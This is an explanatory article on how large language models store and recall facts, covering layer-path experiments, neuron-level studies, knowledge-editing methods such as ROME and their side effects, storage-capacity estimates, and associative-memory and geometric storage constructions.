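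The researchers then tried skipping some of the earlier layers. They fed the unprocessed vectors for "Angela Merkel" into a later layer and filled the layers in between with hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer changed to "English", the model needed one of the skipped layers. In their illustration, a jump to layer 5 fails but a jump to layer 4 succeeds, and the next successful jump is from layer 4 to layer 8. They repeated this until the model had enough information to answer. The remaining layers form a minimal path, in which every layer is necessary.

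The table gives the results for 2,000 correctly completed prompts per model. The path lengths count the unprocessed vectors as a first step.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
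| Prompts with a different path that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |

The paths end early, as earlier work on subject enrichment suggests, but they usually involve several layers. No single layer seems to hold the fact that Merkel's native language is German. The claim that paths skip layers is better supported for Qwen3 than for LLaMA, where two thirds of the paths skip none.

The alternative paths are longer and end much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen3. The model can therefore compute the same answer in more than one way, so damage to one path needn't stop it from recalling a fact. But Hochman and colleagues found these paths by intervening on the model, and they acknowledge that it may not use them in an ordinary run.

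Their results also suggest that the model does not always gather everything it needs about a subject at the last subject token. When they gave the later layers only the final state of the path and replaced everything before it, LLaMA failed on 44.5 percent of its prompts and Qwen3 on 56.1 percent. In those cases, other parts of the model had already taken something they needed from the name at earlier layers. About 15 percent of paths needed information to leave the name in the first layer, which surprised the researchers because the model shouldn't have computed any attribute by then. One possible reason is that the model guessed some of the CounterFact answers, such as Merkel's language, from the name alone.

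Another experiment suggests that recall doesn't always pass through an explicit step of recognising the subject. The researchers took the hidden state at each step of a path and inserted it into a different prompt, to see whether the model could write out the subject's full name. This worked at one or more steps in only 12.9 percent of LLaMA's paths and 9.1 percent of Qwen3's. The models could therefore often supply an attribute even when this test couldn't recover the subject's name at any step. The result isn't decisive, because a neuron could distinguish Merkel from everybody else without making her name easy to write out.

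A minimal path doesn't show whether the model recalled a fact or an association. Most of the prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel", so the hidden states at her name can already depend on the relation. The models tended to use different sets of layers for different relations. They also needed fewer layers for some broad attributes, such as a place's continent, than for more specific ones, such as a company's headquarters, though the order differed between the two models. If this difference also holds for several attributes of one subject, the model must assemble those attributes in stages rather than retrieve them all at once.

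For prompts that put the subject first, Hochman and colleagues cite Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), who found that retrieval could also take place at the relation's tokens and the final token, where deeper layers link the subject and relation to the object. One would expect to find a separate link for Obama's birthplace at these tokens, since they have access to both "Obama" and "born in".

### Looking up an athlete's sport

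In a 2023 project called Fact Finding, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to work out how the early MLP layers look up facts. They gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

For most names, a model can't work out a person's sport from each token separately, because many people share the same first or last name. "Smith" means something different after "Adam" than after "Will". The team concluded that early attention combines the parts of a name at the last subject token, and that several MLP layers then turn the combination into a vector containing the person's attributes. They compared this vector to the one a model initially gives each token, except that it represents a whole name.

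They could read the sport from this vector with a linear projection:

score(sport) = w_sport · h

Here h is the hidden state at the last subject token, which is a list of numbers, and w_sport is a fixed list of numbers for each sport. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives the score. The same three sport lists work across athletes, so the model must represent a given sport in a similar way for different people. This makes the bundle more orderly than a loose collection of associated words.

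The lookup was much harder to understand. Several MLP layers contributed, each building on the ones before, and the team couldn't trace an athlete's sport to particular neurons or to a single layer. They also found no meaningful intermediate steps, such as a group of neurons that first narrowed the choice to two sports. They suspected there wasn't much more structure to find, but couldn't rule out that they had missed some.

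A plausible reason is that no rule connects "Michael Jordan" with basketball or "Babe Ruth" with baseball, so the model has to memorise each pairing. Its layers can spread the pairings over their neurons in any way that gives the right output. Addition is different because a model can use a rule, and researchers can look for the steps of that rule inside it.

This does not necessarily contradict the single neurons that Yona and colleagues found. The two projects used different models, and entity cells were least reliable outside the Qwen2.5 family. The projects also looked for different things. A neuron can help to identify Jordan even if the model connects him with basketball over several layers. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as giving access to facts that the model stores elsewhere in a distributed form.

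As with Kobe Bryant, a sport that can be read from the model could be either a stored fact or an association. Michael Jordan would be a useful test because he played minor-league baseball in 1994. To correctly answer which sport he played that year, the model would have to choose baseball, which it associates with him less than basketball.

### Neurons that carry related concepts

The finding that many neurons contribute to a fact helped persuade researchers to stop studying neurons one by one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) reconsidered this finding in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output, not only at what makes the neuron respond. They read these contributions with the J-lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). They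 then switched neurons off to check their conclusions.

Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that the model stores facts in a distributed but still readable form.

Facts can share parts. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" when a prompt concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John, so someone who looked only at its inputs could easily have missed what the two cases have in common.

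That neuron supplies an object that both facts use, but other parts of the model have to determine when it does so, so the neuron doesn't store either fact by itself. Switching it off could therefore weaken two facts that have nothing else in common. If much of a model works this way, a fact is in the combination of neurons that a particular prompt activates, rather than in any one neuron.

This fits the additive account, in which many weak contributions point to the same answer. It also favours a neighbourhood of related concepts over separate records, since the parts that support a fact have meanings of their own. But related concepts would appear under either explanation, because a model with a specific link between Obama, "born in" and Honolulu would probably also activate neurons for Hawaii when it used that link. To tell the two apart, researchers could compare the neurons that matter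 for Obama's birthplace with those that matter for the city where he taught law. If the same neurons matter for both, the model is probably relying on its general associations with him. If some matter only for the birthplace, and don't simply represent Honolulu or births in general, they would be good candidates for the link.

Such a comparison is only useful if neurons are reasonable units to study, and researchers still disagree about this. The older view is that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have more concepts than neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for this view. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)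 also supports studying neurons. It used plain neurons to reproduce a case study that had previously required a second, specially trained network.

Some of the evidence in this dispute has little bearing on facts, however. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

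Loss is an average over ordinary text, and most of that text doesn't depend on any particular fact. If a rare fact matters for one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 10, the average rises by only 0.00001. A model could lose many such facts and stay within the 2.9 percent, so the weak activations that seem dispensable might include some that matter for obscure people and places. Researchers would have to test recall of those facts directly, before and after switching the neurons off.

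## Editing one fact and testing its neighbours

Researchers can switch neurons off to see what a model loses, or rewrite a fact and see what else changes. If a model stores the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux separately, changing it to English should not affect the model's answers about other French people or other facts about her. The model should, however, now judge the statement that her native language is English as true.

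### Writing a new value for a subject

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues developed to test their account of recall. It treats the second half of one MLP layer as a matrix, W, that maps keys to values. ROME finds the subject's key, computes a value that would produce the new answer, and changes W so that it maps the key to that value.

The key, k\*, is the vector that the first half of the layer produces at the last subject token. It varies a little with the text before the name, so ROME averages it over 50 short random texts that end in the name. To find the value, v\*, ROME searches for a layer output at that token that makes the model answer "English". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Danielle Darrieux is a", which helps to preserve the rest of what it has learned about her. The edited matrix is then

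Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Wk\* is the layer's old output for Darrieux, so v\* − Wk\* is the change the edit must make. C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, limits the edit's effect on directions that many keys share. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is a column, and a column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

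The same formula gives the effect on any other subject with key k:

Ŵk = Wk + a(v\* − Wk\*), where a = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

For Darrieux, a is 1 and the output becomes v\*. A subject with a = 0 is unaffected, while one with a = 0.2 receives a fifth of the change. Spillover should therefore be worst for subjects whose keys are similar to Darrieux's.

At the edited layer, ROME associates v\* with the subject rather than with a subject and relation together, because the key identifies only the subject. The relation affects only the choice of v\*. The layer therefore adds nearly the same value whenever a prompt mentions Darrieux, even if the prompt is about her birthplace, and later layers have to filter it out when it isn't relevant.

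### Three scores for one edit

Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset includes the change to Darrieux's native language. It scores each edit in three ways:

- **Efficacy:** after the edit, the model should give "English" a higher probability than "French" when asked for her native language.
- **Paraphrase:** the same should be true when the question is in other words.
- **Neighbourhood:** for other native French speakers, such as Montesquieu, "French" should still have the higher probability.

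The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed, for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

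Fine-tuning also taught the model the new answers, but the model then preferred those answers for about 60 percent of the neighbours too. ROME hardly affected the neighbours, and its edits still held when the prompts were reworded. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts.

However, the neighbourhood score is a weak test of fact-specific storage because it tests only facts about other people. An edit that made the model answer "English" to every question about Darrieux could still get a perfect score. Some correct answers about neighbours may also be guesses, since a model can complete many CounterFact prompts with a heuristic.

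In one example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine. The edited model then described him as a physician and left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged. But it also wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, which doesn't follow from working in medicine, so it seems to have associated him with medicine in general.

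### When the prompt mentions the edited subject

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't mention Darrieux, so they never supply the key that ROME edited. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) created CounterFact+ by putting the edited statement before each of these prompts. For example, the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English comes before a prompt for Montesquieu's native language. The table gives neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, including those for MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads an edit over several layers.

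| Method | CounterFact (%) | CounterFact+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |

The unedited model also did worse, presumably because the added sentence contains the wrong answer. But its score fell by 20 points, while ROME's fell by 46.

The effect can extend to questions about a different relation. After the researchers used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre. Mentioning the Louvre also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely. A strong association between the Louvre and Rome could produce these results, whereas a stored fact about the Louvre's location should have no effect on Obama's birthplace.

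### Consequences and other facts about the subject

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether edits change the right facts and leave the others alone. Its dataset, RippleEdits, has six tests. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
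|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's other sibling? | Tyka Nelson |
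| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Relation specificity is the most relevant test here because it covers other facts about the same subject. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had succeeded. For popular subjects, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered only 20.6 percent of the relation specificity questions correctly after a ROME edit, so the edit disturbed facts that should have stayed the same. The model scored 22.0 percent on logical generalisation, which means the edit also often failed to change facts that should have followed from it.

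The model did better when the researchers left its weights unchanged and began the prompt by asking it to imagine that the same new fact was true. The two scores were then 78.0 and 57.2 percent. Much of the failure therefore comes from the edit, not from an inability to reason about the change.

A low score for relation specificity doesn't prove that the edit created an association, because the model's wrong answers could be of any kind. In a sample of ROME's failures on LLaMA across the tests, the model gave the original object in 20.5 percent of cases, avoided answering in 45 percent, and produced another wrong object or unrelated text in the rest. Counting how often the wrong answer is the newly inserted object would be more informative. For example, if researchers changed Obama's birthplace to Denver and asked where he taught law, "Denver" would indicate association, while "Chicago" would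 suggest that the model keeps the two facts separate.

### Spillover from current methods

Newer methods are designed to protect other facts directly. AlphaEdit allows only changes to the matrix that have no effect on a sample of keys to be preserved. *SUIT* (2025) compared it with MEMIT and a new method, also called SUIT, on 100 single edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits. Relation specificity was 59.7 percent for AlphaEdit, 50.0 for SUIT and 22.0 for MEMIT. Logical generalisation was between 19 and 26 percent, and all three methods scored zero on the second compositionality test.

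Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found worse results when they tested five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, an edit changed 62.5 percent of the facts that should have followed from it and damaged 64.7 percent of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit did the most damage, at 71.2 percent. Damage was greater for facts whose keys were close to the edited fact's key, as the formula for ROME would predict, though this is only a correlation.

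Huang and colleagues' method raised relation specificity to 72.4 percent on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, compared with 36.1 percent for ROME. However, every method in that comparison also received related facts to edit or preserve. The result shows that an editing method can coordinate several changes when given a list of them, but not that the model works out the consequences of one edit by itself.

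Ordinary fine-tuning can do even wider damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, taught false facts to four recent Qwen and Gemma models of up to 31 billion parameters. They built a network of 432,562 facts, linking any two that shared a subject or object, and retested facts that a model had previously answered correctly. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B got 93.9 percent of the facts directly linked to an updated fact wrong, and 74.6 percent of those five links away.

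After 100 CounterFact updates, the same model also failed on 89.9 percent of questions that shared no entity with the updates. Because the damage fell so little with distance from the updated facts, much of it can't be spillover through a subject's semantic neighbourhood. The damage was much smaller in some settings, such as 9.3 percent for Gemma 4 on another dataset, so it depends heavily on the model and the facts.

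All four models were more likely to lose facts whose answers appeared in many other facts. Name similarity correlated only weakly with the damage (0.05). Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share retrieval routes with many others. Some of the original answers may also have been guesses from a prompt prior, which favours common answers and may be easier to disturb than a stored fact.

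### Locating a fact and overriding it

ROME edits a layer in the range where causal tracing finds its largest average effects. Meng and colleagues also found that edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, so tracing and editing agree on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* examined whether they also agree for individual facts. If tracing finds the layer where a model stores a particular fact, editing that layer should work best.

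The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one in several layers. They measured an edit's success as a share of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability:

rewrite score = (P(new answer, edited) − P(new answer, unedited)) / (1 − P(new answer, unedited))

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing results raised the figure to only 94.8 percent. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13).

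Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making it more probable, tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

The tracing results can still be correct. According to the paper, tracing finds where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing finds where a change can alter the output. Every layer adds to the hidden state, so a strong enough addition in one layer could override what several others contribute. The model may therefore store a fact in some layers even though an edit could insert a replacement in many others.

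A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar conclusion about model behaviour more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* In their example, the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model.

### The old fact under the new answer

If an edit overrides a fact without replacing it, the old answer should be recoverable. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by setting some of the edited layer's weights to zero. They used 3,000 ROME edits to train a single mask that specifies which weights to remove, then applied it to 1,700 edits of other facts. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10 percent of the layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the new one for 82 percent of the unseen edits.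 In 77 percent of cases, the model's top prediction was the same as before the edit. Separate masks for LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen2.5 also reversed most unseen ROME edits, and further masks reversed most MEMIT edits in all three models.

A mask trained on other facts can't supply the correct answer for each new subject, so that answer must have survived elsewhere in the model or in the remaining weights. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress the old fact by making later layers pay too much attention to the new value. This conclusion is less certain, because removing weights from the edited layer also weakens the value itself, which could cause the drop in attention.

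Old answers can also return without any further change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) put text designed to elicit the original answer before the prompt. A fine-tuned LLaMA 3 model gave the new answer to every ordinary edit prompt, but with the added text it gave the old one in 29 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the type of text.

The new answer often behaves like an association too. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods with negated prompts. After MEMIT edits to LLaMA 3 on a version of CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to 98.2 percent of ordinary prompts and to 69.4 percent of prompts ending in "is not". Even when the edit stated that Darrieux's native language was *not* English, for example, the model usually answered "English" to the ordinary prompt. On another dataset, though,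 the new answer followed "is not" in only 6.2 percent of cases, so edited models don't always ignore negation.

Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statements were true. After being edited with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer 93.4 percent of the time but judged only 37.3 percent of the statements correctly. A model can produce "English" after Darrieux's name from a strong association alone, but to judge the statement it has to use the new fact in another way.

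A successful ROME edit shows that one MLP layer can supply a new property of a subject, and that later layers will use it across many wordings. This is good evidence that models can retrieve information the way Meng and colleagues describe, but much weaker evidence that the original fact was a separate entry in that layer. An edit can succeed even while the old fact remains in the model and other facts about the subject change.

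## Storage capacity and the use of shared structure

Editing experiments change a few facts at a time, so they can't show how many facts a model can store. A model has a limited number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If it can't store every fact separately, it can save space by learning what similar subjects have in common. It will then base some answers on those similarities instead of on a stored fact about the subject.

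### Facts as key-value products

An associative memory is a matrix that stores pairs of keys and values as a sum of their products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by a key of length 1 returns that key's stored value, plus every other value scaled by how much its key overlaps with the first. ROME treats an MLP layer in much the same way, and *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) applies the idea to attention weights as well.

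In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues give the example of a key for France and a value for Paris. Suppose that the memory also links Belgium to Brussels, and that each vector has only two numbers:

| Fact | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Belgium → Brussels | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |

The overlap between the two keys (their dot product) is 0.6. Looking up France therefore gives

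W k_France = 1 × v_Paris + 0.6 × v_Brussels = (1, 0.6)

Paris scores 1 and Brussels scores 0.6, so the answer is correct despite interference from the fact about Belgium. Interference adds up as the memory stores more facts. If a third key, for the European Union, also overlapped with France's key by 0.6 and pointed to Brussels, then Brussels would score 1.2 and the memory would return it instead of Paris. So even a memory that stores only separate facts can produce an answer that belongs to similar subjects.

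Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, worked out the most that such a matrix can hold when the keys and values are random. For a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns, the maximum number of pairs, *p*, satisfies

p ln p / d² = 1/2

A matrix with a million weights (*d* = 1,000) could therefore hold about 46,500 pairs, though the formula is exact only for very large matrices. The plain sum of products does not reach this limit because it raises some correct scores much more than necessary and others too little. The best matrix raises each correct score just above the highest score that a competing answer is likely to reach.

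### About two bits per parameter

Some facts take more space than others, so researchers measure capacity in bits. Specifying one of *n* equally likely answers takes log₂ *n* bits. For example, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, because it could plausibly be any of about 500 years.

The standard measurement of storage capacity comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Apart from the name, each person had 47.6 bits of randomly chosen details, such as a birth date and an employer. The researchers used how well a model predicted the names and details to calculate how many bits it had learned, then divided by its number of parameters. After training on each fact 1,000 times,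 the models had a peak capacity of at least 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3.

With only 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference. Removing all the MLP layers also had almost no effect, as long as the model had seen each fact 1,000 times. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, even if MLP layers store most of them in ordinary models.

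Later experiments used other kinds of data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings in *How much do language models memorize?*, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels. In the most recent study of facts, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random fact triples perfectly.

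| Study | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2.0–2.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.78 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples (1,560 or more) | 2.04–2.19 |

The figure depends on the material and the training, but two bits is still a good estimate for facts.

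Basareh and colleagues also found that capacity grows exponentially with a model's width, the number of values in each hidden state. This is consistent with the limit of about two bits per parameter because every entity in their data had its own token, and therefore its own row in the embedding table, the list of vectors that tokens start with. To memorise 49,920 facts, a one-layer model needed a width of only 19 and 4,617 parameters outside the table, but the table had about 316,000.

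At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But ordinary training is much less efficient. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each of those facts appeared 100 times.

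Among real models, larger ones also recall more facts. Li asked 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, up to 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. The logarithm of a model's size explained 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although newer models are much better at reasoning. Li chose questions whose answers are hard to work out from other knowledge, so the result may not apply to facts that a model can partly predict.

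### What a predictable answer saves

Suppose that a model has to learn one fact about each of a million subjects, and that each fact has 1,000 equally likely answers. Each takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Now suppose that a subject's semantic neighbourhood predicts the correct answer 90 percent of the time, and that the other cases are spread evenly over the remaining 999 answers. The information still missing for each subject is

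−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 999) ≈ 0.14 + 1.33 ≈ 1.5 bits

| | Bits per subject | Bits in total | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared structure | 10.0 | 10 million | 5 million |
| Neighbourhood predicts 90% | 1.5 | 1.5 million | 0.7 million |

The second row leaves out the bits needed to learn the shared structure itself, which are few if a small number of patterns cover many subjects. For example, in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a person's employer determines the city where they work. A model that has learned where each company is based needs no further bits to store anyone's working city.

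All 1.5 million bits store exceptions, the 100,000 subjects whose neighbourhood implies the wrong answer. Each exception takes about 15 bits, compared with 10 for a fact in the first row, because the model must also record which subjects are exceptions.

A model with room for only a million bits would therefore do much better to learn the shared structure first. If it stored each fact separately, it could answer for about 100,000 subjects, or 10 percent. If it used the neighbourhood, it would be right for about 90 percent before storing any individual facts. It could then store roughly two thirds of the exceptions, which would raise its accuracy to about 97 percent. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion, that structure reduces the number of independent facts a model must store but doesn't remove the limit on its memory.

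If the associations around Obama suggest that he was born in Chicago, a model would need extra bits to store Honolulu as an exception. Storing it is probably worthwhile because training text mentions him so often. For an obscure person with similarly misleading associations, storing the exception would do little to improve the model's predictions.

The calculation explains why learning structure first would help, but it doesn't show that training follows this order. Zucchet and colleagues' model learned general statistics before facts about individuals. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages when they had enough capacity. When the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

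### A layer built to store arbitrary pairs

Garcia and colleagues start from the opposite case, in which nothing about a subject predicts the answer. The full paper, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), gives a recipe for building an MLP layer that stores any set of key-value pairs without training:

1. Multiply each key by two random matrices, A and G, and multiply the two results together number by number. This gives a longer vector, φ(k).
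2. Add up the products of the values and these longer vectors, as in the associative memory above:

   B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + …

3. To look up a key x, calculate Bφ(x).

The first step reduces interference because the overlap between two longer vectors is approximately the square of the overlap between the original keys. In the example with France and Belgium, the overlap would fall from 0.6 to about 0.36, and so would the score for Brussels.

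For *F* facts, the layer needs a number of parameters proportional to *F* log *F*, which is the best possible rate. This assumes that the keys and values are spread evenly across all directions. In real language models they cluster, which raises the number of parameters needed. The correct answer must also score clearly higher than the alternatives, because attention passes the layer a slightly inaccurate key.

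The tests used one-layer transformers and artificial data. In one task, the model had to find a key among meaningless tokens and give its value. The constructed layers worked, but even the best version needed up to three times as many parameters as a trained MLP, so training evidently finds a more compact solution. In another test, Garcia and colleagues replaced the whole MLP with one that stored a revised set of facts about books and their authors. When they changed 10 percent of the facts, this method scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing success, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit.

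These results show that an MLP can store arbitrary facts efficiently, but the researchers didn't test whether pretrained language models store them this way. The researchers also prove that, under mild conditions, any MLP is equivalent to an associative memory of its own outputs. This equivalence isn't evidence that a trained model stores facts separately, because the proof also applies to an MLP that has learned only associations.

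### Attributes stored in the subject's vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, put the facts somewhere else. In their construction, each subject's embedding has one block of numbers for each relation, and the block contains a code for the answer. Obama's vector might look like this:

| Block | Content |
|---|---|
| Born in | Code for Honolulu |
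| Taught law in | Code for Chicago |

The MLP doesn't store either city. It uses the relation in the prompt to let one block through and set the others to zero, and the same MLP works for every subject. For *N* subjects and *R* relations, the embedding needs a width of

d = 6R log N + 1

Doubling the number of relations roughly doubles the MLP's width, while doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount of width per relation. But every subject still needs its own vector, so the total number of parameters is about the same as for a lookup table. The construction mostly moves the storage from the MLP to the embeddings.

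In this account, a model can store related attributes as a bundle and still recall specific facts. Chicago may be the city most strongly associated with Obama overall, but the relation "born in" selects only the block that contains Honolulu. What the model recalls therefore depends on the subject and relation together, a dependence that the purely additive account lacks.

To see whether training produces such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the models memorised every fact at a width of 128, but needed a width of at least 512 with the subjects' embeddings fixed at random values. The researchers then invented new facts and calculated embeddings to represent them, leaving the MLP unchanged. The model answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so its MLP had learned a general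 way to select attributes. When the width was too small, most wrong answers were other attributes of the correct subject.

The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. The researchers fitted linear probes, similar to the projection for athletes' sports, to the hidden state at the last subject token in five models. On Wikipedia facts that the models could answer, the probes at the best layer in three of these models ranked the correct answer first 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always choosing the most common answer.

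A probe can show that the hidden state contains information about an answer, but not that the model uses it. Some of this information may come from clues in names. On a scale where 1 means the correct answer always came first, the probes for people scored 0.69 at the best layer, but they already scored 0.44 before the first layer, where the vector represents only the last piece of the name, often part of a surname. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 fits the evidence that models gather attributes at the last subject token, but the researchers tested the selecting MLP only in their small models.

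### Chemical elements on a spiral

A model can also save space by giving similar subjects positions in a shared geometry. *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) studied this with the first 50 elements of the periodic table. Atomic numbers increase by one from each element to the next, and elements in the same group (column) have similar chemical properties.

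The researchers placed the elements on a spiral in three dimensions:

position = (cos θ, sin θ, r), where θ = 2π × group / 18

Here r is the atomic number. Magnesium (number 12) and calcium (number 20) are both in group 2, so they have the same angle but different heights. Lei and Cooper fitted a linear map between these positions and the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B. They predicted each element's hidden state from its position and the hidden states of the other elements. They then inserted the prediction at layer 20 of 80 in a prompt asking for the atomic number.

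With the better spirals, more than 70 percent of the model's answers were within 2 of the correct number. A random number from 1 to 50 would be that close about 10 percent of the time. Shuffling the atomic numbers or the angles made the results much worse. The model can therefore use an element's position in a geometry shared across elements, without the hidden state it would normally compute for that element.

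But an error of 2 in the atomic number would confuse magnesium with neon or silicon. The shared geometry gives a good approximation, and the model may need something more specific to the element to get the exact number. The periodic table is also unusually regular. No comparable pattern connects people's names to their birthplaces, so this kind of geometry would save much less space in storing birthplaces.

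Lei and Cooper also found that, until the later layers, they could read an element's group about equally well whether the prompt asked about its group or its atomic number. This is consistent with the model first retrieving several attributes of the element and later selecting the one the prompt asks for. But the two attributes aren't independent, since an element's atomic number determines its group.

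### What training makes a model store

Both constructions show what a network can store. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues examined which kind of storage training produces. They trained models to memorise the links in invented networks, which the models could do in two ways:

lookup: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

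geometry: score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Φ(u) is the vector for item u. In a lookup, the vectors are arbitrary and W records which pairs are linked. In a geometry, the vectors themselves encode the links, and items a few links apart are also close together.

In one experiment, the network of items consisted of separate paths leading out from a central point. The models were trained only on individual links, but their vectors for the first and last items on a path became more similar to each other than to the vectors for items on other paths. The models had thus formed something like a semantic neighbourhood, which included items that had never appeared together in training.

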